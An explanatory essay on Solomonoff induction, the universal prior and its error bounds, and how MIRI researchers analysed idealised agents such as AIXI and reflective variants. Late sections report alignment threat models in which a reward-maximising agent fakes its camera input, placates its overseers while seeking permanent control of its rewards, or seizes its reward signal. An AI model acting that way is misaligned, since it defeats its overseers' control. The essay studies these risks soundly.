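# Arbital's page on Solomonoff induction and the universal prior

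## What the Arbital page says and the universal prior it describes

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical method for predicting how a sequence of data will continue. It combines the forecasts of every predictor that can be written as a computer program. Simpler programs start with more weight, and the weight then shifts to the programs that forecast the data well. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed the method in the 1960s. Nobody can run it because it needs infinite computing power, but computer scientists and philosophers discuss it as a possible model of ideal prediction.

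Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works on the safety of advanced AI, wrote *Solomonoff induction* (2015) for Arbital, a website that explains mathematics and AI alignment. He published the page on 5 August and last revised it that December. It is two paragraphs long and opens with three questions. What probably comes next after 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8? What will a robot probably see next, given three years of video from a webcam? Will the sun rise tomorrow?

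Each question is about how a record continues. A list of past sunrises is a string of 1s, and the webcam's video is a much longer string of digits. Arbital's *Solomonoff induction: Intro Dialogue*, a companion piece in which an enthusiast called Blaine explains the method to a sceptical computer scientist called Ashley, gives the size of a single video frame as about 66 million bits. The answer is always a set of probabilities. After 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, the number 13 is very likely but not certain, because a more complicated rule might match the Fibonacci numbers (each the sum of the two before it) up to this point and then differ from them.

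The page defines Solomonoff induction as taking every computable algorithm for predicting future data from past data, weighting each by its simplicity, and updating the weights on the actual data. It says this method makes only a bounded amount of error relative to any computable way of predicting, including an exact copy of the reader. Yudkowsky concludes that the method is a kind of rational ideal for predicting sequences, though nobody can implement it. He also holds that studying this ideal can give important insights into how real, limited reasoning should work.

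Arbital placed the page under two broader ones, "Inductive prior" and "Methodology of unbounded analysis", which is about what people could and could not do with unlimited computing power. The Intro Dialogue was under the Solomonoff induction page. The Arbital project ended in 2017, according to *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*, an announcement by the team behind the discussion forum LessWrong. LessWrong now hosts Arbital's public content, including Yudkowsky's text.

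### Priors that can learn

A prior is a set of starting weights, one for each hypothesis, fixed before any data arrives. Bayesian updating multiplies each weight by the probability its hypothesis gave to what happened, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. A hypothesis that gave the outcome a high probability gains weight at the expense of the others. Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi (2007) point out in *Algorithmic probability* that it is usually easy to tell how probable the data would be if a hypothesis were true, but much harder to say how probable the hypothesis was before anyone had seen any data. Solomonoff's theory is an answer to the second question.

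Not every prior is suitable for induction. Yudkowsky's *Inductive prior* compares two ways of forecasting flips of a coin with unknown bias. One is Laplace's rule of succession, which follows from treating every possible bias as equally likely at the start. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives the chance of heads on the next flip as (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). For example, after 4 heads and 26 tails, the chance is 5/32. If the coin lands heads a quarter of the time, the forecasts settle near a quarter.

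The other prior treats every sequence of heads and tails as equally likely. This makes learning impossible, though the prior seems to express only ignorance. Thirty heads followed by a tail is as likely as 31 heads, so after thirty heads in a row the chance of heads on the next flip is still one half. Laplace's rule gives 31/32.

"Assume nothing" is poor guidance because both priors spread belief evenly over something. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) illustrate this in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* with 1,000 draws from an urn of black and white balls. One can spread belief evenly over the possible numbers of black balls or over the possible sequences of draws. Roughly 10³⁰⁰ sequences contain exactly 500 black balls and only one contains none, so spreading belief evenly over sequences means being nearly certain that the urn is balanced.

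Laplace's rule also misses patterns in the order of outcomes, because it tracks only how often each outcome has occurred. After 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, it puts the chance that the next digit is 1 at (4 + 1)/(8 + 2), or one half, and it will never detect the alternation. We could add alternation to the list of hypotheses, then repeating triples, then the Fibonacci numbers. Adding every pattern that a program can express gives the universal prior.

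### The weighted sum over predictors

A quantity is computable if some program can work it out in finite time, however long. A predictor in this setting takes the bits seen so far and returns the probability that the next bit is 1. The probability it gives a whole string is the product of the probabilities it gives each bit in turn. Laplace's rule, for instance, gives the string 000 a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4.

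If the predictors are p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, with weights w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on, their mixture gives a string x the probability

P(x) = w₁p₁(x) + w₂p₂(x) + w₃p₃(x) + …

Every weight is positive, and the weights sum to at most 1. The predicted probability that the next bit is 1 is the probability of the string extended by a 1, divided by the probability of the string so far. Updating the weights after each bit and taking the weighted average of the predictors' current forecasts gives the same answer.

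The prior gives simpler predictors larger weights. A universal machine is a computer that can run any program. Once one is chosen, a predictor's length is the number of bits in the shortest program that describes it on that machine. The standard weight for a predictor of length n is 2⁻ⁿ. If Laplace's rule took 16 bits to write down, which Ashley in the Intro Dialogue calls a tad optimistic, its weight would be 1/65,536. Choosing a different machine can change the lengths, and therefore the weights.

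Ashley spots a flaw in the recipe as first stated. If "0", "1" and "01" are all valid programs, their weights are 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4, which add up to 1.25. The usual fix is to require that no valid program be the beginning of another. If "0" is valid, for example, no other valid program can start with 0. Kraft's inequality then guarantees that the weights add up to at most 1.

"Simplicity" here means the length of the program, not its running time or memory use. One commenter on Yudkowsky's page took it to mean memory use, and another corrected them. Arbital's dialogue justifies counting only length on the grounds that each extra line of code is a choice among alternatives that must share a finite amount of probability, while running the same code for longer involves no such choice.

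The finite total probability also explains why the weights have to fall. There are infinitely many programs, and at most 99 of them can each have more than 1% of the total. On any list of hypotheses, ordered by any measure of complexity that puts only finitely many at each level, the weights must therefore shrink towards zero as complexity grows. Ashley correctly objects that this argument doesn't depend on using program length to measure complexity. It shows that complicated hypotheses must eventually get little weight, but not how to measure their complexity.

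A mixture of four predictors can show the mechanism. Suppose a fair coin has weight 1/2, "always 1" has 1/4, "always 0" has 1/8, and "alternate, starting with 1" has 1/8. The codes 0, 10, 110 and 111, none of which is the beginning of another, would get these weights. Before any data, the chance of a 1 is 1/4 from the coin (half of its weight), 1/4 from "always 1" and 1/8 from the alternating predictor, for a total of 0.625. Now suppose the data is 1, 1, 1, 1.

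| Data so far | Fair coin | Always 1 | Always 0 | Alternating | Chance that the next bit is 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0.625 |
| 1 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 0 | 1/5 | 0.6 |
| 1, 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 | 5/6 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0 | 0 | 9/10 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1/9 | 8/9 | 0 | 0 | 17/18 |

The first 1 slightly lowers the chance of another 1. It eliminates "always 0" but raises the share of the alternating predictor, which now predicts a 0. The second 1 eliminates the alternating predictor, and from then on the coin's weight relative to "always 1" halves at every step.

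If the fifth bit were a 0, "always 1" would drop out as well and only the coin would remain, so later bits would not change this mixture's predictions. The full universal prior could still adjust its predictions, because it also gives some small weight to "four 1s and then a 0, repeated" and every other computable continuation.

### The same prior from random programs

The universal prior has another standard definition, which at first sight has little to do with averaging predictors. Take a universal machine, flip a fair coin for every bit of its input, and ask how likely its output is to begin with the string x. Solomonoff (2003), in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, starts from this picture. In symbols,

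M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over the minimal programs p whose output begins with x.

A program is minimal if it no longer produces x when its last bit is removed. The restriction to minimal programs prevents double counting. The factor of 2⁻ⁿ for a program of n bits is the probability that n fair coin flips produce those bits in order.

Rathmanner and Hutter derive the same factor without mentioning coins. Consider all inputs of some great length L and treat them as equally likely. A program that needs only n bits ignores whatever follows them, so 2^(L−n) of the 2^L inputs behave exactly like it, and its share is 2⁻ⁿ. Treating all inputs as equally likely therefore favors short programs, because they can be padded out in more ways. A string of a hundred 1s, an example from Hutter and colleagues, shows the effect on data. Fair coin flips would produce that string with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰,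 about one in 10³⁰. A short program that prints 1s also produces it, and random input is far more likely to begin with such a program.

In the Intro Dialogue, Ashley asks why programs that output fixed strings should lead to the same answers as programs that output probabilities, given that a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) has no source of randomness. Blaine has heard that the answers agree but admits to not quite seeing why. The randomness comes from the input, since random bits copied to the output are equivalent to flips of a fair coin. The four-predictor mixture is an example. Suppose a machine reads one of the codes 0, 10, 110 or 111. After 0 it copies the rest of its input to its output, and after each of the other codes it prints the corresponding fixed pattern. Only two minimal programs begin their output with 1, 1, 1, 1. One is 01111, the copying code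 followed by the data, which has five bits and counts 1/32. The other is 10, which counts 1/4. Their total is 9/32, the same as the weighted sum, in which the coin contributes 1/2 × 1/16 and "always 1" contributes 1/4.

Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, prove that this works in general. An input to a universal machine consists of a code for a particular machine, followed by the input for that machine. The chance that coin flips produce the code is the weight of the corresponding predictor, and the chance that the remaining flips make that machine print x is the probability the predictor gives to x. Summing over all codes turns the random-program definition into a weighted sum.

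Wood and colleagues also prove the converse. Given a weighted sum with any positive weights that a program can approximate from below, they construct a universal machine whose codes reproduce those weights, splitting a weight over several codes where it is not a power of one half. Earlier work had shown that the two definitions agree up to a constant factor. The 2011 paper shows that they yield exactly the same class of priors, apart from a technicality about the empty string, so choosing a universal machine allows the same range of priors as choosing the weights.

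The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg reviews the theory in *Solomonoff Induction* (2026), where he builds on a result from his earlier *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability* (2015). Random input from a biased coin leads to the same class of priors as input from a fair coin, and so does input from any other computable source that gives no single infinite sequence a positive probability. With these sources, an n-bit program's weight would no longer be exactly 2⁻ⁿ.

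### Programs that stop producing output

Every predictor so far has always produced a forecast, but programs in general may not. A random input may make the machine print a few bits and then halt, or compute forever without printing anything more.

Suppose the code 111 instead makes the toy machine print 1, 1 and then run forever without further output. The string 1, 1 now has probability 1/8 from the coin, 1/4 from "always 1" and 1/8 from the stuck program, for a total of 1/2. The string 1, 1, 1 has probability 5/16 and the string 1, 1, 0 has 1/16, which add up to only 3/8. The missing 1/8 is the stuck program's share, since it never prints a third symbol. A probability assignment that can lose probability in this way is called a semimeasure. The universal prior is a semimeasure and so, in general, are the members of its mixture.

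No program can list exactly the programs that never get stuck, which makes it hard to fix the problem by admitting only those. Sterkenburg sets out the argument for functions on whole numbers. Suppose some program could list every computable function that always returns an answer, as f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on. Define a new function g whose value at i is fᵢ(i) + 1. It is computable and always returns an answer, but it differs from every function on the list, so the list is incomplete. If the list may also include functions that sometimes return no answer, the contradiction disappears, because g can be on the list at place i provided that fᵢ(i) has no value. All programs, including those that get stuck, are easy to list because they are strings of bits.

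The standard construction therefore mixes all semimeasures that a program can approximate from below. For each string, the program produces estimates that rise towards the true value, but it doesn't indicate how close they are. This class contains every computable predictor. It also contains the mixture itself, whereas a mixture of all computable predictors would not itself be computable.

This refines the page's phrase "every computable algorithm". Read literally, the phrase describes a mixture over only computable predictors. That mixture is mathematically legitimate, and by Sterkenburg's account it was one of the models in Solomonoff's original paper, but no program can list its members. The universal prior, as the literature usually defines it, also includes predictors whose probabilities a program can only approach. The difference matters little for the page's purposes, because its claim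 about bounded error requires only that the mixture contain a computable copy of the reader, which it does on either reading.

Solomonoff preferred to rescale the probabilities at each step, as in his 2003 paper, so that those of the two possible next bits add up to 1. The prediction formula in the Intro Dialogue also does this, without comment, by dividing by the combined probability of the two continuations. In the altered toy machine, rescaling makes the chance of a third 1 5/6 instead of 5/8. The drawback is that a program can no longer approximate the rescaled prior from below.

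Wood and colleagues show that, without rescaling, every universal prior of the standard kind loses some probability after every string. This happens because, for any length n, a short piece of code can run another program and stop it once the other program has printed n bits, and random input will sometimes contain that code. A few researchers have tried to interpret the missing probability as the chance that the data, or even the universe, ends. Sterkenburg is unconvinced. He argues that if any prediction problem can be written as a string of bits, the end of the data could be written into the string too. He regards semimeasures as mainly a formal device for obtaining a class that contains its own mixture.

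In *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964), Solomonoff proposed four models of prediction, one of which based prior probabilities on the lengths of the inputs that make a universal machine print the data. Solomonoff wrote in the abstract that "few rigorous results are presented", and thought the first model was probably equivalent to the others. Around 1970, Leonid Levin, a student of Andrey Kolmogorov, supplied the precise framework of semimeasures and defined the universal prior as a mixture.

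## The guarantee of bounded error and the argument from a copy of you

Yudkowsky's guarantee, that Solomonoff induction makes only a bounded amount of error relative to any computable predictor, follows from one inequality. Take the weighted sum P(x) = w₁p₁(x) + w₂p₂(x) + … and delete every term but one. None of the deleted terms is negative, so for any member i of the mixture

P(x) ≥ wᵢ × pᵢ(x).

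Whatever the data, the mixture gives them at least the probability that each member gives them, multiplied by that member's starting weight. Mathematicians call this property dominance.

Log loss turns this into a statement about error. A forecast's log loss is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. A forecast of 1/2 costs one bit, a forecast of 1/4 costs two, and a forecast of 1 that comes true costs nothing. The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its bits, and logarithms turn products into sums, so a predictor's total loss on x is −log₂ p(x). Taking logarithms on both sides of the inequality gives

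total loss of the mixture ≤ total loss of member i + (−log₂ wᵢ).

For a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, the last term is n, so a predictor with an n-bit program can beat the mixture by at most n bits in total, however long the data are. The proof assumes nothing about the source of the data, so Sterkenburg states the bound for every sequence. The bound also holds for semimeasures, and rescaling them can only raise the mixture's probabilities.

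We can check this limit on the four-predictor mixture from the previous section. On the data 1, 1, 1, 1, its forecasts for the bits that occurred were 0.625, 0.6, 5/6 and 9/10, giving losses of 0.68, 0.74, 0.26 and 0.15 bits, or 1.83 bits in total. "Always 1" lost nothing and had a starting weight of 1/4, so the mixture can lose at most 2 bits more than it did, which here means 2 bits in total. If the 1s continue, the mixture's probability for the whole string falls towards 1/4 without reaching it, and its loss rises towards 2 bits.

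At this point the mixture is 2.17 bits ahead of the fair coin, whose total loss is 4 bits. Suppose the fifth bit is a 0. The mixture gave that a probability of 1/18, so its total loss rises to exactly 6 bits, against 5 for the coin. The mixture is now one bit behind, the most that the coin's weight of 1/2 allows, but it lost more than three bits to the coin in a single step. The limit applies to the running total, so the mixture can also lose any lead it had. In the Intro Dialogue, Blaine describes each bit of disadvantage as "spent permanently" out of a fixed allowance, which is right only if the mixture never gets ahead.

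### The copy of you

The Arbital page applies the inequality to one particular member of the mixture, an exact copy of the reader who is looking at a string of 1s and 0s and trying to predict the next one. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. Some program computes the probabilities that you would give.
2. That program has a finite length of n bits.
3. The universal prior gives every such program a positive weight, in this case 2⁻ⁿ.
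4. By dominance, the mixture's total log loss never exceeds yours by more than n bits.

The last two steps are mathematics once someone has chosen a universal machine, but the claim that your predictions are computable is about the world. Sterkenburg separates the idea that nature produces only computable data, which he considers hard to evaluate, from the more plausible idea that any prediction method people can develop is computable. The copy argument doesn't require computable data, but it does assume that a brain is computable, and a brain is part of nature rather than a method that somebody wrote down.

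Random noise in the brain is not a serious obstacle, because the program can average the probabilities you might have given to the string, and the log loss of that average is never more than your own average loss. It also matters little that people rarely attach a number to the next bit. The program needs some rule for turning hunches into probabilities, but the bound holds for any computable rule.

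A more important restriction is that the copy's only input is the string. What you already know is part of the program and adds to its length. If a colleague later tells you how the string was made, the copy doesn't have that information, and the theorem no longer limits how much better you can predict than Solomonoff induction. The Intro Dialogue avoids this problem by making the string a record of everything a person has sensed, starting in the womb.

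Ashley and Blaine suppose that an infant brain's wiring instructions take up 7.5 or 75 megabytes, and that an adult's hundred trillion synapses might take up a petabyte. These are rough guesses, but the argument works for any finite length.

However, how useful the guarantee is depends on the size of the number. As an invented example, the program that copies you might be 10¹⁵ bits long. At a million bits a second, that much data takes about 32 years to arrive. If you predicted every bit correctly and with certainty, the guarantee would still hold even if the mixture did no better than coin flipping for all of that time.

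During those 32 years, the comparison with you adds almost nothing to the guarantee. The mixture also contains a fair coin, which has a very short program and loses exactly one bit per bit of data. The mixture's loss on N bits can therefore never be much more than N, so its disadvantage relative to anyone can't be much more than N either. Your copy can only tighten that limit once the data exceed 10¹⁵ bits.

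But the inequality holds for every member at once. If a program of a million bits predicted the data as well as you do, the mixture could never fall more than a million bits behind you, however long your own program was. Blaine uses this reply when discussing a simulated copy of the mathematician Terence Tao. He expects "far less than a quadrillion bits of error", because a short program could specify a universe with simple physics in which a vast civilization arises and makes excellent predictions. He admits that it isn't obvious how to extract those predictions. His expectation is reasonable but unproven, and it is hard to replace with a precise figure. Jan Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, notes that a sequence may always have a shorter program than the one we know, and that no algorithm can find the best bound.

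The infant is a less exotic example of a shorter predictor. Its 75 megabytes are 600 million bits, or ten minutes of data at a million bits a second. Blaine then imagines raw webcam video at about 4 billion bits a second. He says that after one second the mixture already predicts most of the next frame's pixels at least as well as a baby does. The theorem doesn't establish this, because it limits only the mixture's total extra error relative to the baby. With an allowance of 600 million bits, the mixture could do one bit worse than the baby on every bit of about nine frames, and those frames could come at any time.

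### What kind of error is bounded

The guarantee bounds extra log loss, which is not the same as extra wrong guesses. But when a member with weight w predicts the data perfectly, the guarantee also limits wrong guesses. Whenever the mixture favors the wrong bit, it gives the right one a probability of at most 1/2 and so incurs at least one bit of log loss. Leike shows that the mixture can then guess wrongly at most −log₂ w times. If a k-bit program generates the sequence, the mixture makes at most k wrong guesses in total.

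When the data are random, a bound on extra log loss doesn't always bound the number of extra wrong guesses. Leike considers two predictors that both know a coin is fair, one of which always guesses heads and the other always tails. Their log losses are identical, but the difference between their numbers of wrong guesses is a random walk. Its typical size grows with the square root of the number of flips and is about 80 after 10,000 flips. However, if the true probabilities always stay at least some fixed distance from one half, the expected number of extra wrong guesses is bounded too.

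The Solomonoff mixture can predict terribly and still have bounded error relative to you, because you may predict terribly too. Leike describes a sequence, due to Shane Legg, in which each bit is the one that a given predictor considers less likely. If that predictor is the Solomonoff mixture, it loses at least one bit at every step. By dominance, your total loss on the same sequence is at most n bits lower than the mixture's.

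Proving that the predictions are good requires an assumption about the data. Solomonoff's convergence theorem assumes that a computable random source, such as a biased coin, generates the data, and that the source's program is k bits long. At each step, the mixture's error is the squared difference between its probability for the next bit and the source's. The expected total of these errors over an infinite sequence is at most (k ln 2)/2, where ln 2 is about 0.69.

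The proof uses dominance again. The squared difference at each step is at most half the mixture's expected extra log loss at that step, measured with natural logarithms, and those extra losses add up to at most k ln 2. For a source with a 1,000-bit program, the expected total of the squared differences is therefore at most about 347, so the mixture's probability is wrong by more than 0.1 on fewer than 35,000 bits on average, however long the data run. Solomonoff proved this for the rescaled prior and reports that Peter Gács extended it to the prior without rescaling, for which the bound is much larger.

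A stronger bound holds if a k-bit program generates the data with no randomness. Let the error at each step be the probability that the mixture gives to the wrong bit. The errors then sum to at most k ln 2 plus a constant. *Monotone Conditional Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* derives this in one line. If the mixture gives the correct bit probability a, the error 1 − a is at most −ln a, and the sum of −ln a over all steps is the mixture's total log loss in nats.

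Leike calls the convergence fast because the total error is small, and slow because the mixture always keeps some weight on programs that follow the rule up to a certain position and then break it. Such a program is short if the position is easy to describe, as with the trillionth bit, so the probability the mixture gives to a break rises again at these positions. The rises become rarer, but there is no computable bound on how quickly this probability falls to zero.

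### Patterns that fix only some of the bits

Often we only care about some of the bits. Suppose every second bit repeats the one before it, as in 00 11 00 00 11, while the others follow no known rule. Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane showed in 2011 that the mixture's errors on the repeated bits shrink to zero, but they gave no rate. This left open whether the sum of those errors stays bounded, as it does when a program generates the whole sequence.

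Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, prove that for some computable patterns the summed error on the fixed bits is unbounded. On suitable strings of N bits, it reaches the order of log N/(log log N)², which grows very slowly. The sum of the squared errors does stay bounded. Their bound on it is exponential in the length of the program that checks the pattern, and they don't know whether a polynomial bound is possible.

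Bauwens and Kuznetsov obtain a much better bound for classification, where the data alternate between inputs and labels and only the labels matter. Their example is telling black-and-white films from color ones. The classifier may be simple, but any realistic account of which films exist is very complicated, so Solomonoff's theorem for the whole sequence gives a poor bound. They show that if a k-bit program computes the labels within a fixed computable time limit, the sum of squared errors on the labels is at most about k³ times a power of log k. The sum of the unsquared errors can still grow without limit, even when every label is 0. An "online" version of the universal prior, which takes the inputs as given and assigns probabilities only to the labels, restores the bound of k ln 2 plus a constant.

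None of this contradicts the Arbital page, which compares total error over all the data. A predictor that gives even odds on the free bits and is certain about the repeated ones loses N/2 on N bits, so by dominance the mixture loses at most N/2 plus the length of that predictor's program. The mixture's loss on the repeated bits can therefore grow without limit only if it saves a matching amount on the free bits by finding structure that the even odds miss. Similarly, a person who can classify films but can't predict their frames might keep beating the mixture on the labels while falling behind on the frames. The copy-of-you argument doesn't limit the person's advantage on the labels alone.

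### Does the theorem justify program length?

In the comments on Yudkowsky's page, M Yass asks whether we have, or need, any empirical evidence that algorithmic simplicity is "the ideal and ultimate absolute prior". Yass suspects that another measure might do better, such as a program's speed or its cyclomatic complexity (the number of independent paths through its code), and hopes that someone has compared such measures on a large collection of algorithms. Another commenter, Gurkenglas, replies that Solomonoff induction already includes any other form of induction as a hypothesis, which "will replace it after finite error if it outperforms".

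For computable rivals, the theorem supports most of this. One example is the speed prior, which penalizes programs for long running times as well as for length. Leike describes a computable version, which therefore has a finite program and a place in the mixture. Its total lead over the mixture can never exceed the length of that program. "Replace" is too strong, though, because a successful rival gains weight but a third predictor may gain more. Sterkenburg also points out that for any two universal predictors of the standard kind, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge, although dominance keeps their total losses within a constant of each other.

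Gurkenglas also objects that nobody can compute the running time or memory use of every program. This is a weak argument for using program length, since the universal prior is uncomputable and the speed prior is computable.

Yass asked why program length should be the right measure, and the reply doesn't answer that. The proof of dominance needs only positive weights. Someone who weighted programs by cyclomatic complexity, with a positive weight for each, would get the same theorem with different constants, and could tell Gurkenglas that program-length induction was already in *their* mixture, provided that a program could approximate their weights from below. Sterkenburg concludes that these predictors are reliable because of dominance, and that it is unclear what Occam's razor adds.

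Program length is the best choice in one sense. In *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, Leon Lang (2025) compares all the weightings that a program can approximate from below. Giving each predictor the weight 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the length of the shortest program that outputs its position in a standard list, yields the best error bounds up to an added constant. But any other such weighting that gives every predictor some weight assigns each string the same probability as this one up to a constant factor, and Lang calls the choice "ultimately arbitrary".

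The constant depends on how much code it takes to state the rival measure. The measures Yass lists all take little code to state on any ordinary machine, so if a program can approximate the resulting weights from below, none of them could gain a large lead. A measure could lead by millions of bits only if its definition contained a lot of information about the data. Solomonoff recommends putting such information into the universal machine by giving short codes to concepts that a researcher expects to be useful.

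## How MIRI researchers used the ideal

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit, co-founded by Yudkowsky, that works on the alignment of advanced AI. Its researchers treated Solomonoff induction as a complete description of ideal prediction and looked for failures that were not due to limited computing power. Arbital calls the general approach unbounded analysis, which means studying how to solve a problem with unlimited computing power before asking how to solve it with real computers.

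### Chess with unlimited computing power

Arbital's main example is chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, and argued correctly that a person was operating it from inside. He also argued that no machine could play chess, because chess moves, unlike steps in arithmetic, do not follow necessarily from the ones before, and the opponent is free to choose.

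Claude Shannon's 1950 paper, the first on computer chess, contains the idea Poe lacked, which is that a program can search every legal continuation and pick the move with the best result it can force. The search is finite because a game ends in a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. But it is far too long for any real computer, so Shannon also described programs that search less deeply and judge positions by counting pieces. By the time Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, researchers had found several further ideas, such as alpha-beta pruning, which skips lines of play that can't change the choice of move.

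Arbital concludes that if you can't solve a problem with unlimited computing power, you can't solve it with less. This is true almost by definition, since an unlimited computer can run any program that a limited one can. The more useful point is that someone who can't describe a program even in principle doesn't yet understand what the program has to do. "Choose the move with the greatest ideal goodness" doesn't describe a program unless it comes with a way to calculate goodness.

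Arbital acknowledges two pitfalls. One is to simplify away the hard part of a problem. For example, to study how an AI could safely build a successor at least as capable as itself, we might give the AI unlimited computing power and let it simulate the successor exactly. But an exact simulator has to be larger than what it simulates, so this solution only covers successors weaker than their builder. The other pitfall is to hide the difficulty in a term that nobody can calculate. For example, an agent might add up the ordinary effects of each action and the expected value of any effects on its own hardware, without instructions for calculating that expected value.

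### From a predictor to an agent

Solomonoff induction only predicts, and in 2000 Marcus Hutter extended it to an ideal agent, AIXI, that also chooses actions. At each step AIXI outputs an action and receives a percept, made up of an observation and a number called the reward. Each of its hypotheses is a program that takes the actions so far as input and outputs percepts. The programs start with the usual weights for their length, and AIXI eliminates those whose output differs from the percepts it receives.

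AIXI then looks a fixed number of steps ahead. For every plan, including plans that react to later percepts, it averages the total reward over the remaining programs according to their weights. It outputs the first action of the plan with the highest average, then repeats the calculation after the next percept.

Suppose only two programs still match the record. In a 10-bit program, pressing the left button gives a reward of 1 and pressing the right button gives 0. In a 12-bit program, the rewards are reversed. The shorter program has four times the weight, so the expected reward on the next step is 0.8 for left and 0.2 for right. AIXI presses left. If the reward is 0, only the 12-bit program still matches the record, and AIXI presses right from then on.

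Yudkowsky (2015), on Arbital's page about AIXI, compares the agent to the perfect rolling sphere of elementary physics, which is unrealistic but necessary for understanding anything more complicated. The page calls AIXI a watershed because it was the first complete specification of an unbounded agent, and therefore the first agent whose misalignment anyone could point out exactly. AIXI maximizes the rewards it receives, and its equation doesn't refer to what people meant those rewards to represent.

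In *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (2015), Nate Soares of MIRI imagines an agent that is rewarded when smiling faces appear on its video input. A capable agent could put a photo of smiling faces in front of the camera and make sure it stays there. If people handed out the rewards and punished attempts to seize control of them, the agent would placate those people while it looked for a way to take permanent control of the rewards.

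Soares also cites a real case of an unforeseen shortcut. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary search to design an oscillating circuit, and the search found one that used its own tracks as a radio to amplify signals from nearby computers.

Rewarding AIXI for outcomes instead of observations is difficult. Suppose the goal is to make diamond, defined as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. AIXI's hypotheses are arbitrary programs, and nothing in them labels the part that represents carbon atoms. If the best hypothesis describes the world using quantum mechanics, it may contain nothing that exactly matches our idea of an atom. Soares calls this problem ontology identification.

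### A predictor outside its world

In Solomonoff's setting, the predictor and the world exchange data but are otherwise separate. A real predictor is part of the world, which can alter or destroy it. Researchers call an agent in this position "embedded."

Limiting Solomonoff induction to what a very large computer could run doesn't solve the problem. Soares considers a predictor that includes only programs below a certain length, each running for at most t steps between observations. The predictor needs more than t steps to run them all. Any world that contains it must also take more than t steps, so the predictor assigns zero probability to its own existence.

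The full universal prior has no such limits, and as a semimeasure it belongs to its own mixture. But each forecast is a ratio of two of its probabilities. A program can produce estimates that converge to this ratio, but it can't approximate the ratio from below. The mixture therefore leaves out worlds in which something acts on its exact forecasts, such as a world that always outputs the bit the mixture gives the lower probability.

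Even with a more powerful computer, the predictor would still be missing from its own hypotheses. With a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether any ordinary program will eventually stop, we could run Solomonoff induction. But the predictor would then be a machine with a halting oracle, and the oracle can't answer questions about such machines.

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) avoids this by letting an oracle answer some questions at random. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "Is the probability that machine M outputs 1 greater than p?", where M may consult the same oracle. The oracle always answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

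The test case is a machine that asks the oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. An oracle that always gives the same answer is wrong, because the machine then always does the opposite of what the oracle said. If the oracle instead answers yes half the time, the machine outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half, the only case in which the rules allow a random answer. The paper proves that some oracle satisfies the rules for all such questions at once.

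Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015), in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, define a version of Solomonoff induction that uses machines with access to a reflective oracle. The oracle gives an answer even when a machine might run forever, so every hypothesis always yields a forecast. The new predictor is itself a machine of this kind, and its hypotheses can include worlds that contain it. Its forecasts converge to the true probabilities in any world that such a machine can generate. If the world always outputs the bit to which the predictor assigns lower probability, the forecast settles at one half and the oracle's random answers break the tie.

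The same construction gives a version of AIXI whose hypotheses include other agents like itself. Agents that learn they share a world with other such agents play roughly a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing only their own strategy. One example is Matching Pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Two ordinary programs that tried to play by simulating each other would never finish, but agents with a reflective oracle each choose heads half the time.

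Reflective oracles don't exist in the real world, a limitation acknowledged in the 2015 presentation. A real predictor can't always calculate what another program will output, so it needs a way to be uncertain about mathematical facts.

Reflective oracles have a further benefit within the theory, though. In the earlier example, every second bit of a sequence repeats the one before. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, constructs a hypothesis that is certain about the repeats and copies the predictor's own forecasts for the free bits. With a reflective oracle, this hypothesis is in the mixture. It predicts the free bits exactly as well as the predictor does, so dominance limits the predictor's total log loss on the repeated bits to the length of the rule plus a constant, whatever the source of the free bits. The ordinary universal prior doesn't have this guarantee.

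### Can AIXI learn that it is fragile?

In 2014 Rob Bensinger of MIRI argued that an embodied AIXI would behave as if it were immortal. AIXI predicts its percepts, and because they have never ended, it has no evidence to favor programs that stop over shorter programs that continue. It might therefore drop an anvil on its head to see what would happen. In his follow-up dialogue, *The Problem with AIXI* (2014), Bensinger considers using rewards to teach AIXI to avoid damage. One speaker objects that punishment would come too late once AIXI had smashed itself.

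An AIXI specialist, replying anonymously, rejected most of this. The specialist argued that death can be represented as an endless observation of "nothing" with a fixed reward, perhaps the worst possible, and that AIXI's hypotheses include this possibility. Any learner may fail to know that anvils are dangerous before it has relevant experience, and people could teach AIXI by giving it bad rewards when it takes smaller risks, as adults teach children. If damage to the robot gives one action the effect of another from step 718 onwards, AIXI can learn that too, because such a world is computable. The specialist conceded that AIXI can't fully understand its own workings, but doubted that any agent can. The specialist also accepted that AIXI might learn to seize its reward signal, and that preventing this for long might be very hard.

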